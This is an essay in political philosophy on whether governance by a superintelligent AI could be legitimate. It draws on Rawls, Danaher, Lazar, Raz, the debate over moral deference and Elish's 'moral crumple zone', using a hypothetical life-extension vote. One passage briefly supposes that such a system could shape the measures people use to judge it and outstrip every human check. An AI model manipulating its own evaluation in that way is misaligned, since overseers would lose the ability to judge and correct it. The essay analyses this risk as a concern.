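John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons they can all understand. Jürgen Habermas requires legitimate law to come out of real discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent governor would fail both tests, because citizens couldn't assess its reasons and it wouldn't be a participant in human discussion.

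The long-life vote does somewhat better, because people discussed the programme and made the final choice. Everyone can also assess the reason "it adds two centuries of healthy life", but they can't assess "the new attachments are better, but we can't explain why". If the case for the programme depends on the second reason, opponents have a reasonable complaint under Rawls's demand, even though they lost a fair vote.

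Better tools for reading an AI's reasoning would address part of this complaint. Rost separates *opacity*, where people can't yet see how a system reached its conclusion, from *incomprehensibility*, where they could see every step and still not follow it. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it. Rost thinks that only incomprehensibility is a structural problem, and that solving it will take new political theory.

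In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher worries about a more gradual loss of understanding. He defines *algocracy* as government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He argues that legitimate decisions must allow participation and understanding, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces both. In his example, an algorithm in Amazon warehouses puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the algorithm.

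Danaher thinks citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors behind a system's decisions, not just know its general purpose. He also doubts that human review solves the problem, because reviewers may not understand the system either, or only a few experts may be able to. The long-life vote lets people participate without much comprehension, so it meets half of his requirement.

He thinks better results and fairer treatment might outweigh the loss, so he doesn't conclude that people should always resist algocracy. Two centuries of life would be a very large benefit. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity is not wrong in itself, but makes government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to those constraints in the same way as human officials.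 This leaves open what would make rule by an algorithm illegitimate, but the people who run the long-life programme would still have duties, including a duty not to hide a known risk.

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) offers a more achievable standard. He asks what people use power for, how they use it and who has the right to use it. Good results settle only the first question. For power over important matters to be legitimate, a reasonably competent citizen must also be able to find out whether the right people are using it in the right way.

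Suppose a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of who they are. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Lazar argues that the order gives the passer-by no reason to obey, because nobody can tell a real constable from an impostor.

Citizens don't have to understand every detail to meet Lazar's standard. Voters who don't grasp what the new attachments are like could still check that officials counted the votes honestly, that doctors are giving the version of the treatment that people approved, and that someone has the power to stop it. But Lazar also compares authorising power to giving consent, and says that both are doubtful when people don't know what they are permitting. Millum and Bromwich's account of valid consent raises the same difficulty. Lazar's view therefore supports a vote for a trial within clear limits much better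 than a vote to let the system change people's attachments as it sees fit.

### Should authority pass to the system?

The philosopher Joseph Raz bases authority on how well it serves the people under it, rather than on votes or shared reasons. On his *service conception*, a person has authority over others if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following that person's instructions than by judging for themselves. The instructions then replace their own judgment on the matter instead of being one more thing to weigh.

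Suppose a mountain guide picks the correct path at 95% of forks and a hiker picks it at 70%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the guide is right 89% of the time. The hiker already has a reason to get home safely, and can best act on it by following the guide without reconsidering the choice at every fork.

This could move authority from the voters to the system. If the system judged better than people which treatments served their health, people would have reason to follow it, and a vote by people who understood less might add nothing. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI government. If it worked for every question, human laws would have authority only where people judged better than the system. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the related question of whether human law would remain sovereign if superintelligent agents existed.

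Critics of Raz say that giving good guidance isn't enough for authority. One critic, quoted in Fabienne Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise*, holds that there can be no reasons that replace a person's own "without the standing to hold accountable". On this view, even an excellent guide can't simply take charge of a stranger, because nobody gave the guide a position they would have to answer for.

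Rost objects that people need a track record to know that an authority serves them well, and a far more capable system could shape the measurements they use to judge it. The system might also change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it.

The long-life programme raises two further problems. First, Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and how to love other people seems to be one of these, if anything is. Second, his account depends on reasons that people already have. People have reasons to avoid dementia, so the system could earn authority about that. But if they haven't yet formed values about the new attachments, they may have no existing reasons for the system to serve.

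### Taking someone's word about right and wrong

Without claiming any authority, the system could tell voters that the new attachments are good, and they could believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with accepting a moral verdict this way.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems odd to hold a moral view only because someone else said it was true, when people happily rely on others about train times or the weather. This is hard to explain if there are moral facts and some people know them better.

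Alison Hills answered, also in 2009, that people should want moral *understanding* as well as moral knowledge. She imagines Eleanor, who has always eaten meat. Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend whether it is wrong, and believes her when she says it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she can't explain why or work out what to think about a similar case, and if she stops eating meat, she won't be acting on the reasons that make it wrong.

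David Enoch defends relying on others' moral judgment in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He describes a friend whose judgment about their country's wars has been better than his own. He argues that if deferring to the friend makes him less likely to support an unjust war, he owes it to the possible victims to defer. Insisting on his own judgment would make other people bear the risk of his mistakes.

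Enoch's argument seems right when lives are at stake and the adviser is more reliable. Hills's concern remains, since it would still be better to understand, but that is a weak excuse for harming someone. Enoch's argument could also apply to the long-life vote, because the result would affect children who can't vote.

It is hard to tell whether the adviser is more reliable. Enoch can look back at earlier wars and see that he came to agree with his friend, but nobody has a similar record for changes in attachment. Voters might reasonably trust the system because it had been right about other moral questions, but only if they could judge those questions themselves and had reason to think this one was similar.

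Hills's concern also has a practical side. If the system described a new version of the treatment next year, voters who had only taken its word about this one wouldn't know whether the same verdict applied, so they would have to ask again about each new version.

### Who gets the blame?

Suppose that after eighty years most people regret the programme. Its developers could point out that 60% of voters had approved it.

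The result might be what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on what the panel led them to believe. The Detroit investigators who took the blame for a false facial recognition match were in a somewhat similar position.

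Voters who read that they would "love more widely" could be in the operators' position too, having the final say but only rubber-stamping the decision. The vote would then make them look accountable without having given them real control.

They would still be partly to blame, because they knew they didn't understand the change and could have refused or waited. It seems fair to hold them responsible for taking the gamble, but much less so for the particular harm that followed. *Public Conception of Political Authority* supports a similar division, arguing that citizens are responsible for rules an institution makes "in our name" only if those rules reflect the citizens' own perspective. Their perspective could include a decision to risk a great deal for a longer life, but not a judgment about attachments that none of them could form.

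Somebody else has to answer for the parts of a ruling that the people making it don't understand. Rost uses central banks to show how this can work even when most people can't follow the decisions. A bank's reasoning may be obscure, but its governor has to testify to legislators, who have economists to help them, and politicians can eventually replace the governor. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. But they all weaken together when a system is far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on someone being able to judge how well the system is doing.

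*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that government by algorithm becomes "governance by no one" if it lacks justifications, identifiable authors and a real chance to have decisions reconsidered. A vote gives a decision an author, at least nominally. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly says that AI in general gains legitimacy because people delegate judgment to it, but that this legitimacy is often more procedural than substantive.

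Deciding who is responsible for what before anyone votes would help. A law could make the developers liable for any harm the system had forecast but not clearly disclosed, and for failing to look for harms they could have found. The public would then be responsible only for accepting the risks it knew about, including the risk of approving something it didn't understand.
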